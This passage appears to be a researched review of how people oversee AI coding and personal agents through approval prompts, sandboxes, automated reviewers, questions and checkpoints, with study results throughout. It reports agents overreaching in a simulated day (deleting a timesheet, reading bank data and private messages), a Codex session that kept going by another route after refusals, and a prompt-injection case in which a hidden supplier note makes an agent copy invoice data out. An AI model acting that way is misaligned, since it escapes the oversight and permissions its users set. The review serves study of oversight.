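With an approval prompt, the user decides whether an action runs, but someone else has usually decided which actions need a prompt. With a sandbox, whoever sets the limits controls what the agent can do, and the agent makes its own decisions within them. OpenAI sets some of these limits for its own staff. It requires them to run Codex in a sandbox, lets Codex reach expected websites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

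Standing rules give authority to the people who write them, and those people may disagree. In Claude Code, a company can set a deny rule that no employee or reviewer can override. The company can also give the reviewer a soft rule against an action, but an employee can override that rule by adding an exception. Claude Code ignores reviewer settings stored in a project's own files, because otherwise anyone who could edit the project could grant the agent new permissions.

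With an automated reviewer, a model makes each decision, but the vendor writes most of the criteria. Anthropic lets users read its default rules, add to them or replace them. A user who adds a soft rule without including the defaults loses all the built-in soft rules. Users cannot edit the reviewer's instructions for interpreting their words, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March arose in that part. Users of Amazon's Kiro depend on two companies, because its reviewer currently runs on an Anthropic model.

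Vendors can also change the criteria after a user has started relying on them. Claude Code's auto mode used to block any direct push to a project's default branch, the main version of its code. From version 2.1.203 it allowed routine pushes to that branch, and from version 2.1.211 it allowed pushes to almost any branch, though it still checked their content. Unless she had written her own rule, a developer who installed these updates gave the agent more authority over her team's code, perhaps without knowing it.

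## Do people stop harmful actions when an agent asks for approval?

People who use coding agents approve almost everything the agents ask to do. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Giri and Raina found nearly the same rate, 97.1%, in a one-week sample of sessions with the command-line version of Kiro. In that sample, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls.

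### What a 97% approval rate means

Many users may well click through prompts by reflex, as Anthropic takes its figure to suggest, but the approval rate alone cannot show this because most of the actions are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user ought to refuse 20 of them. A careful user who refuses those 20 and, out of caution, ten harmless ones approves 97%. A user who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but on average stops fewer than one of the 20 harmful actions.

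Nobody knows what share of requests users should refuse in ordinary use, but it is probably small. In OpenAI's example of Codex at work, the automated reviewer refused about 1% of requests. If all its decisions were correct, a user who made no mistakes would have approved about 99%, which is more than Claude Code's users approve.

The rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started that way. The 97% therefore underrepresents the people least willing to read prompts.

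Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions, so they do not simply approve whatever an agent proposes. But a rejected plan is rarely harmful. A plan to move the Berlin meeting, rebook the flight and email Tomasz gives the user several things to disagree with, and she may reject it only because she wants a later flight. A request to run one command gives her much less to disagree with. The difference in rejection rates suggests that people use their authority more when a decision concerns what they want done, but it does not measure how carefully they read either kind of request.

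### One dangerous command in a coding session

Measuring how often people stop harmful actions requires knowing which actions are harmful, so Anthropic used a known dangerous command in an experiment published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed the dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

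The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often each caught a command that the other let through, and subtraction gives the remaining numbers.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

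The table also shows roughly how much a person would add as a second check. If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. That 5% is only six commands, too few for a precise estimate, but a user would probably catch little of what auto mode misses.

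Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous prompt. If it did not, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been those who worked fastest and read least.

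The testers would not have lost anything of their own if the agent had deleted a file, and because they were paid to get through a session, they had a reason to keep clicking. It is also unclear how many could recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described on his blog, calls them developers.

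Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The article does not list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless ones the testers and auto mode refused. The 89% is hard to judge without knowing how many harmless commands were refused, because a reviewer can catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. Willison accepted that constant prompts do not make people safe, but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode withstands instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

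These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often developers protect their own code, but they are less likely to change the finding that auto mode catches more harmful commands than people do. Even if people were five times as likely to refuse a command that threatened their own files, they would catch 68%, still well below auto mode's rate.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action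 that the user had not explicitly requested.

Here the users' own work was at stake, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose ten of every 10,000 sessions caused serious harm in each mode. If the safety systems flagged those ten among 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions per 10,000, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

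Users also chose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally will use manual approval where mistakes do the most damage. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm because the work was riskier, not because of the approval prompts. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's result but is only weak further evidence for it.

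### Actions beyond the request

Yan studied people who may have more trouble with technical prompts than programmers do. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up in the evening. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks it had been given. The other seven were overreach:

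- phoning the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight run and sending the other ten to the participant. People in the third group first set an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of Yan's four consequences.

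| | Approval of every action | Automated review with escalation | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants for approval, so the 53.9% measures people's decisions and not the model's. They approved nearly half of these actions. The model also spared each person eight prompts.

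The users' own rules did worst, mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreaching actions this group faced, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered approval prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants had therefore explicitly approved nearly 90% of the overreaching actions that ran.

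For private information, "ask" rules protected participants less than "never" rules would have. A "never" rule would have kept the assistant from reading bank transactions and private messages, and it could still have done everything it needed to do. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they did not know what would come up that day. But when prompted, many approved actions like those they had ruled out in questions before the simulation. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt for the matching action, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

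It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more at the prompt. Part of the difference could be selection, because choosing "never" kept the actions people were most likely to refuse from reaching the prompt. Selection cannot explain the whole shortfall, since the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people felt that their rules had already dealt with the risks, but Yan's data are not enough to tell. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so they probably had little reason to suspect that one arrangement protected them less.

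Some approvals may also have been sensible. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, even if the participant welcomed it. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people allowed the call to the airport, which many travellers would want. Excluding that call, the group refused about 68% of overreaching actions.

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was small. Among the 94 participants from the first stage, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, so the later recruits did not create the gap. The rules group also blocked less overreach than the automated review group, but that difference was not statistically significant when the analysis included all participants and corrected for multiple comparisons.

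### Why people refused 14% in one study and 60% in another

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants refused 59.6% of overreach when every action needed their approval. The studies differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap, but other research suggests which ones matter.

Harmful actions were far more common in Yan's study, where they made up seven of 18 prompts, than in Anthropic's, where testers saw one planted command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity in tasks such as baggage screening and reading medical scans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching for targets in images. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to report that no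 target was present. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change.

Greater reluctance to refuse could, in principle, explain the entire gap, even if the people in Anthropic's result were just as good at recognising harmful actions as Yan's participants. Yan's participants refused 59.6% of overreach and 5.9% of necessary actions. In the standard model of such decisions, each action looks more or less suspicious, and a person refuses any that exceed her threshold. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for harmless and harmful actions, Yan's figures put the two curves 1.8 standard deviations apart. With the same curves, a person whose threshold was high enough that she refused only 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's result, would refuse about 0.2% of harmless ones.

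This is only an illustration, because Anthropic did not publish the testers' refusals of harmless commands. Judging a command also differs from spotting a knife in a suitcase. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, but a user who approves an action may never find out. The smaller studies in their analysis tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished.

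A game about coding agents gives more direct evidence that expectations matter. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 timed decisions by players to approve or deny an agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them. They missed a third of the threats overall but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of the commands that Anthropic described as clearly dangerous. The players chose to play a game about security and may have known more than the testers, but their results show that people can spot a dangerous command when they expect one.

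Players also blocked many harmless commands, which would slow a developer down in real work. They blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

The wording of the prompt also affects whether people stop a harmful action. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount involved. Prompts from coding agents often show only a command, so the user has to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Wauters's players faced the same problem and approved the command "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time, although the agent's log just above the prompt showed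 that the script would send data to an outside address.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied the information in the prompt while keeping half of the requests harmful. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A note hidden in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who has not followed the earlier steps.

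Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, using one of four designs:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
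| The same facts, arranged to state the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging it may have helped further, but with 20 people per design, that difference could be due to chance. The fullest prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend nearly half an hour more on them, and would presumably be more tempted to stop reading them.

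The participants' main task may also explain some of the gap. Yan told people that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, whereas Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study that the prompts interrupted. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate for a position, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Participants were not warned about security, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. This was harder than answering a prompt, because they first had to realise that there was something to question, but it also suggests that people concentrating on a task overlook what the agent is doing.

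There is less reason to think that the testers did worse because of their backgrounds. Technical knowledge should help people read commands, but Li and colleagues found that experts were more susceptible than others in some scenarios. Careful code review may not carry over to approving actions either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some actions without a close look. None of these studies gave the same prompts to programmers and non-programmers under the same conditions, so the effect of expertise is unknown.

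Anthropic's result is probably the better guide to everyday coding, despite its artificial setting, because in both cases dangerous requests are rare and arrive while the user is busy with something else. Yan's result may be closer to what happens when a person sets out to check an agent's decisions.

### What practitioners think they are approving

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, nearly half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they may have overestimated how careful they were.

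In the survey, 73% of practitioners said they fully understood what their agents did, although almost half of the interviewees described their own understanding as partial or absent. Practitioners best understood what they could see, such as changes to files and the agent's trace. They were less sure how an agent decided when to ask for permission or what it did with their data. Almost 63% of survey respondents had doubts about whether agents did what they reported doing.

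Practitioners therefore relied on rules of thumb, checking whether an action fitted the task, how far its effects could reach and whether the agent was working in an isolated environment. Some checked only the file name or the command. Around three-quarters paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access.

These habits make more sense for protecting files from damage than for protecting secrets. An agent can read a password without changing anything on the machine. Most practitioners said they would never grant access to sensitive data, but they can refuse only if they notice that a request involves it. In Wauters's game, players missed 35% of commands that reached outside the task, such as opening files of login credentials, which was three times their miss rate for obviously destructive commands.

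Users may also approve requests without considering them carefully. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Others approved quickly because they had a deadline. Salerno and colleagues warn that a system that learns from past approvals could treat those given out of fatigue as preferences and start approving the same actions automatically.

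Refusals can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and it then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits the refusals were meant to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. If the user in the itinerary example refused the 07:00 flight, she might want a later one, or not want to rebook at all until Tomasz had agreed to Monday.

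## When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent should ask often enough to avoid mistakes such as booking the wrong flight, but not so often that it saves its user little work. One way to decide is to estimate how well acting, asking and doing nothing would each turn out for the user on average, and choose the best option. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this reasoning to software in which either the person or the program can take the lead.

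Horvitz's example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was high, it opened her calendar and filled in an appointment. If it was in between, LookOut asked her. It could also do less when unsure. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed her the most relevant week instead of guessing. Similarly, an unsure LLM agent could draft an email without sending it.

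### The threshold for asking

Horvitz gave a value to each combination of what the software does and what the user wants. The comparison is easier to follow as costs. For an LLM agent considering an action, five quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that it has misread the user, so that the action is wrong
- *H*, the harm from a wrong action that nobody can reverse, such as a non-refundable fare
- *U*, the cost of noticing the mistake and undoing the rest
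- *I*, the cost of an interruption, including the time the user needs to get back to what she was doing
- *V*, what she loses if the agent leaves undone something she wanted

A wrong action causes a loss of *H* + *U*, so acting has an expected loss of *p* × (*H* + *U*). Doing nothing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *V*. Asking causes a loss of *I*, provided the user's answer settles whether the action is right. Asking is therefore better than acting when *p* is greater than *I* / (*H* + *U*), and better than doing nothing when *p* is less than 1 − *I* / *V*.

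Suppose a question takes £1 worth of the user's time in the itinerary example. Booking the wrong flight would cost her £60 that she cannot get back, plus £10 worth of time to sort out. The agent should therefore ask before booking if its chance of being wrong is above 1/70, or about 1.4%, so it should ask even if it is 95% sure she means the Berlin meeting. If it moved the wrong meeting in her itinerary, noticing and reversing the mistake would take only £2 worth of her time. The threshold is then 50%, so at 95% sure it should move the meeting without asking. Under a rule such as "ask when less than 90% confident", the agent would book the flight without asking, because the rule doesn't account for how much a mistake would cost.

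The option of doing nothing matters most when the agent acts on its own initiative. If it finds a change that would save the user £4, and asking her about it costs £1, asking is worthwhile only if there is more than a 25% chance that she wants the change.

An unwanted action disrupts the user more when she is absorbed in something else, so the agent needs more confidence before acting. Horvitz also found that people wanted time to read a message before LookOut offered help, and more time for longer messages.

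*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to choosing which question to ask. The agent lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility, and estimates how much her possible answers to several questions would improve its final choice. It asks the question with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for bothering her, or acts if no question's benefit exceeds the penalty. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the experimenters supplied the stakes, which an agent working for a real user has to estimate. For instance, they made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal game.

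### When to check a longer task

The threshold above applies to one action, but small risks add up over a long task. If an agent has a 5% chance of error at each of ten steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer might therefore add a checkpoint, a planned pause for the user to check the agent's work.

For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use existing agents to see how they checked the agents' work. The five tasks included booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight people were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. Most followed a pattern that Zhou and colleagues call CDCR, for confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. The user first checks whether the result is right. If it is not, she reads through the steps from the beginning to find the first error and tells the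 agent how to correct it. The agent then redoes that step and everything after it.

In two of the 40 runs, however, people fixed the finished file themselves. Other people could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake, for example when it chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

Zhou and colleagues model where to place checkpoints to minimise the expected time for the whole task. They assume that results are clearly right or wrong, that an error spoils every later step, and that the user doesn't need to recheck anything before the last checkpoint she approved.

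For the ten-step task, assume that the agent takes 10 seconds to run or redo a step. The user takes 10 seconds to check a result, 3 seconds to inspect one step when looking for an error, and 20 seconds to explain a correction. Redone steps can fail again at the same 5% rate, and the user checks again after each correction. The expected times, in seconds, are:

| | One check at the end | Checks after steps 5 and 10 |
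|---|---|---|
| First run of all ten steps | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Checking results | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| Inspecting steps | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| Explaining corrections | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Redoing steps | 28.9 | 15.8 |
| Total | 162.2 | 156.0 |

The halfway check takes 10 seconds and saves about 16, mostly because the agent has less to redo. The check would no longer be worthwhile if returning to the task took the user another 10 seconds. It also wouldn't be worthwhile at a 1% error rate, because it would save only about 3 seconds.

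The total also counts a second of the agent's work as equal to a second of the user's attention. If we count only her time, the halfway check takes 10 seconds and saves 3. The check makes sense if she is waiting for the result, but much less sense if she is doing something else while the agent works.

Longer tasks have many possible schedules of checks. Zhou and colleagues find the best one by working backwards from the last step, calculating at each point which next checkpoint gives the lowest expected time. In a simulated 16-step task, their method placed checks at almost every step when the agent's accuracy per step was 70% or lower, and only at the end when it was 99%. If a few steps were especially unreliable, the method placed more checks around them.

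### A test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with a single check at the end and once with the model's checkpoints. The added checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 people (81%) preferred them.

Nearly all the benefit of added checks came from catching early errors. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but they increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

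The average saving probably overstates how much time people would save in ordinary use, even with agents as unreliable as these. Every run in the comparison contained a planted error. At the accuracy rates used in the model, about a third of runs would have had no error, and checks during those runs would only have added time. The participants also had nothing else to do while the agent was working, which was 78% of the total time. Someone who leaves an agent running during a meeting might not welcome the interruptions.

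### Errors that agents fix themselves

In Zhou and colleagues' model, an agent that makes a mistake stays off course until the user steps in, but real agents often recover by themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents working in desktop applications and on websites. The agents fixed 725 of these errors without help.

Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every annotation. The annotations record when each error began, when the agent showed signs of noticing it, and when later evidence showed that the problem was gone. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed on the next step and got back to the airline's site three steps later. In 172 cases, an agent recovered without showing any sign that it had noticed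 the error.

Agents fixed 54.8% of their errors in the desktop set and 32.8% in the web set, although the two sets used different models and tasks. Recovery typically took two steps in the desktop set and three in the web set. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9%.

An agent that stops as soon as something looks wrong may interrupt its user over a problem it was about to solve. Routine checks are also less useful when an agent can fix its own errors. If the agent in the ten-step example fixed half its errors before anyone looked, the effective error rate would fall to about 2.5% per step. The halfway check would then take 10 seconds and save only about 8.

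Waiting is still risky, because agents never fix many of their errors. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they had fixed all their errors, but only 18% when they had fixed some and 20.6% when they had fixed none. Duan and colleagues counted an error as fixed once it no longer interfered with the task, even though its other effects may have remained. For example, an agent that emails the wrong person can then email the right one, but the wrong person still has the first email. It makes sense to give an agent a few steps to fix a spreadsheet formula, but to have it check with the user before it does anything irreversible.

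Ideally, a system would interrupt only for errors that the agent will not fix. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that identified between 59% and 75% of these, depending on the model running the agent. But the predictor started from errors that annotators had already found, while a system watching a live run would have to find them first. The researchers also did not interrupt any agents, so they could not test whether waiting produced better results than interrupting.

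### Agents' estimates of their own errors

All these calculations need a reasonable estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong, and agents tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models, now about a year old, attempt 100 coding tasks, then asked agents built on the same models how likely each finished solution was to be correct.

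| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If a question costs £1 and a wrong solution costs £2, the agent should ask when the chance of error is above 50%. GPT-5.2-Codex would estimate that chance at 27% on average and go ahead, although it was actually 65%.

Lowering every confidence estimate by a fixed amount would not show the agent which solutions to ask about. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the agents rated the correct one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their confidence generally fell during a run, but by about the same amount whether they went on to succeed or fail. Telling them to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

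*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found overconfidence, but on short Python tasks the models predicted better than chance which ones they would solve. Training can also make confidence ratings more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), Hathidara rewarded a small agent for confidence ratings that matched the outcome. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its ratings would therefore be more useful for deciding whether to consult the user at the start than for deciding when to stop midway.

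These studies measure whether an agent will succeed at a task, not whether it has understood the user. An agent might be rightly confident that it can book a flight and still book it for the wrong meeting.

### How well models judge when to ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack information. They removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each of 300 software and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated person for the missing details, but many of the gaps became apparent only after work had started.

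With complete instructions, four leading models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5% to 39%. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, resolved 61% of the gaps in its instructions, and just over half of its questions were relevant. No model solved more than 9.4% of the software tasks. The test was demanding because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that resolved 80% of gaps would resolve all of them in a four-gap task only about 41% of the time, if its chances of resolving each were independent.

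Questions can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld details from agents and supplied them at different points in the work. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal solved 40% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it halfway through raised it only to 44%. Learning which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through. When the models could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

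Based on this evidence, the agent in the itinerary example should ask which Friday meeting the user means before doing anything else. It can wait to ask about fares until it has seen them.

Newer models still ask less in practice than their judgements suggest they should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) showed ten models a proposed action and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, request information or refuse. It then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten asked less often when they had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. The cause is unclear, because the task version also hid the proposed action and did not mention permission.

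The judgements partly reflected the expected harm of acting. Models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to most models, which is worrying for agents that send emails to colleagues. The scenarios were short and invented, and some varied more than the feature they were meant to isolate.

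Three of the models were also tested on cases where a written rule settled whether to ask, and they averaged at least 97% accuracy. When an action has serious consequences, it is therefore safer for the agent to follow a clear standing rule that covers the case than to rely on its own estimate of when asking is worthwhile.

### What a question costs

The threshold is also based on the assumption that every question burdens the user equally. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each question a burden score of one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is unnecessary. Two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they judged the conversation with the higher total score more tiring 75% of the time. Needless questions, such as asking a customer to confirm her only order,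 were mostly what made a conversation tiring, and the number of words mattered little.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limiting an agent to between one and three questions reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73% and preserved 86% to 94% of the agent's task score. But much of that score did not depend on asking questions, and the limits preserved only 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from asking.

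The models differed greatly in how well they used questions. On telecom tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 on average and scored 31.9 points higher than it did without asking, while the much older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and scored 5.5 points higher. A developer could reasonably let a model ask more questions if it uses them well.

Zhang and colleagues compared a formal estimate of each question's value, adapted from Dong and colleagues' method, with letting three GPT models choose their own questions under the same limit. The formal method chose less valuable questions and earned 4.6 fewer points for the same burden on the user. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers worked better, reducing the burden by a further 13% across all eight models with little loss in performance.

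Even this measure leaves out how one question affects the next. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. If a user catches a mistake with probability *c*, asking is better than acting only when *p* is greater than *I* / (*c* × (*H* + *U*)). For the £70 flight mistake, the threshold rises from 1.4% with a perfectly attentive user to about 8% if she catches 17% of mistakes, as the testers did early on, and to 29% if she catches 5%, as they did later. An unnecessary question early in the day therefore takes time to answer and also makes later questions less useful.

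These catch rates come from prompts that people could dismiss by clicking "allow". A question such as "Do you mean the Berlin meeting or the video call?" may have a higher catch rate, because the user has to read it to answer.

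## Do people and agents do better when they plan and act together?

Approval prompts and questions give users one decision at a time. Users can also share the work with the agent by editing its plan before it runs, splitting the steps with it, or taking over partway through. A user and an agent together often get better results than the agent alone, but few experiments test whether they do better than the user alone.

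### Editing, assigning and taking over

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype in which the agent doesn't start until the user accepts its plan. The agent asks a question if the task is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can rewrite the steps or ask for changes. For the Berlin trip, she could add "No flights before 10:00".

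While the agent works, the user can take control immediately by pausing it or clicking in its browser. The agent can also hand the user a step it cannot do, such as passing a test that blocks automated visitors, but its instructions are to try everything else first.

Twelve people used Magentic-UI for an hour to do three tasks at the same time, which were ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. They took over when the agent was slow or wrong, for instance when it chose Monday prices after being told to use a weekend day. The agent did not always follow changes to the plan, and one person complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Only five of the 12 said they would like to use the system frequently. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether editing plans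 and taking over improved the results.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that works inside a researcher's project document and lets her assign each step of a plan to herself or the agent. She might choose a few important papers, have the agent find related ones, and then compare them herself. The agent pauses when it reaches one of her steps. She can also correct the output of a finished step, such as a list of papers, and change the rest of the plan based on what she has learned.

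Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one of their own research questions and an ordinary chat interface for another, with the same underlying agent. Their median rating of how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat. They found Cocoa about as easy to use as chat and did not rate Cocoa's results as more useful.

In these sessions, the researchers gave most steps to the agent, partly because they were curious about what it could do and had little time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading and the central ideas. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much of the work people want to do themselves.

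*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension that makes it easy for a user to take over from an agent. The agent highlights its next action, explains it, and carries it out within five seconds unless the user objects, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The user can also pause the agent and do as many steps as she likes before handing control back. The extension records her steps and translates them into the agent's own list of actions, so the agent can continue from where she stopped.

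| 27 website tasks | Tasks completed | Average steps by the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 1.1 |
| Person with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model | 81% | 4.2 |

CowPilot is unusual in comparing a person and agent working together with a person working alone. The pair's advantage was small, at fewer than two tasks out of 27, and the people tested were three of CowPilot's own authors. The larger benefit was that the person took far fewer steps. But this count leaves out the effort of watching the agent's steps, about six per task. With the weaker model, the person still took fewer steps than when working alone, but the pair completed fewer tasks.

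### Why people trust a plan that will fail

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing and step-by-step control with 248 people in four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could check each action, a third could do both and the fourth could do neither. Those who checked actions could accept the agent's choice, give it feedback or specify a different action. Everyone worked through the same six simulated tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. The agent's initial plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

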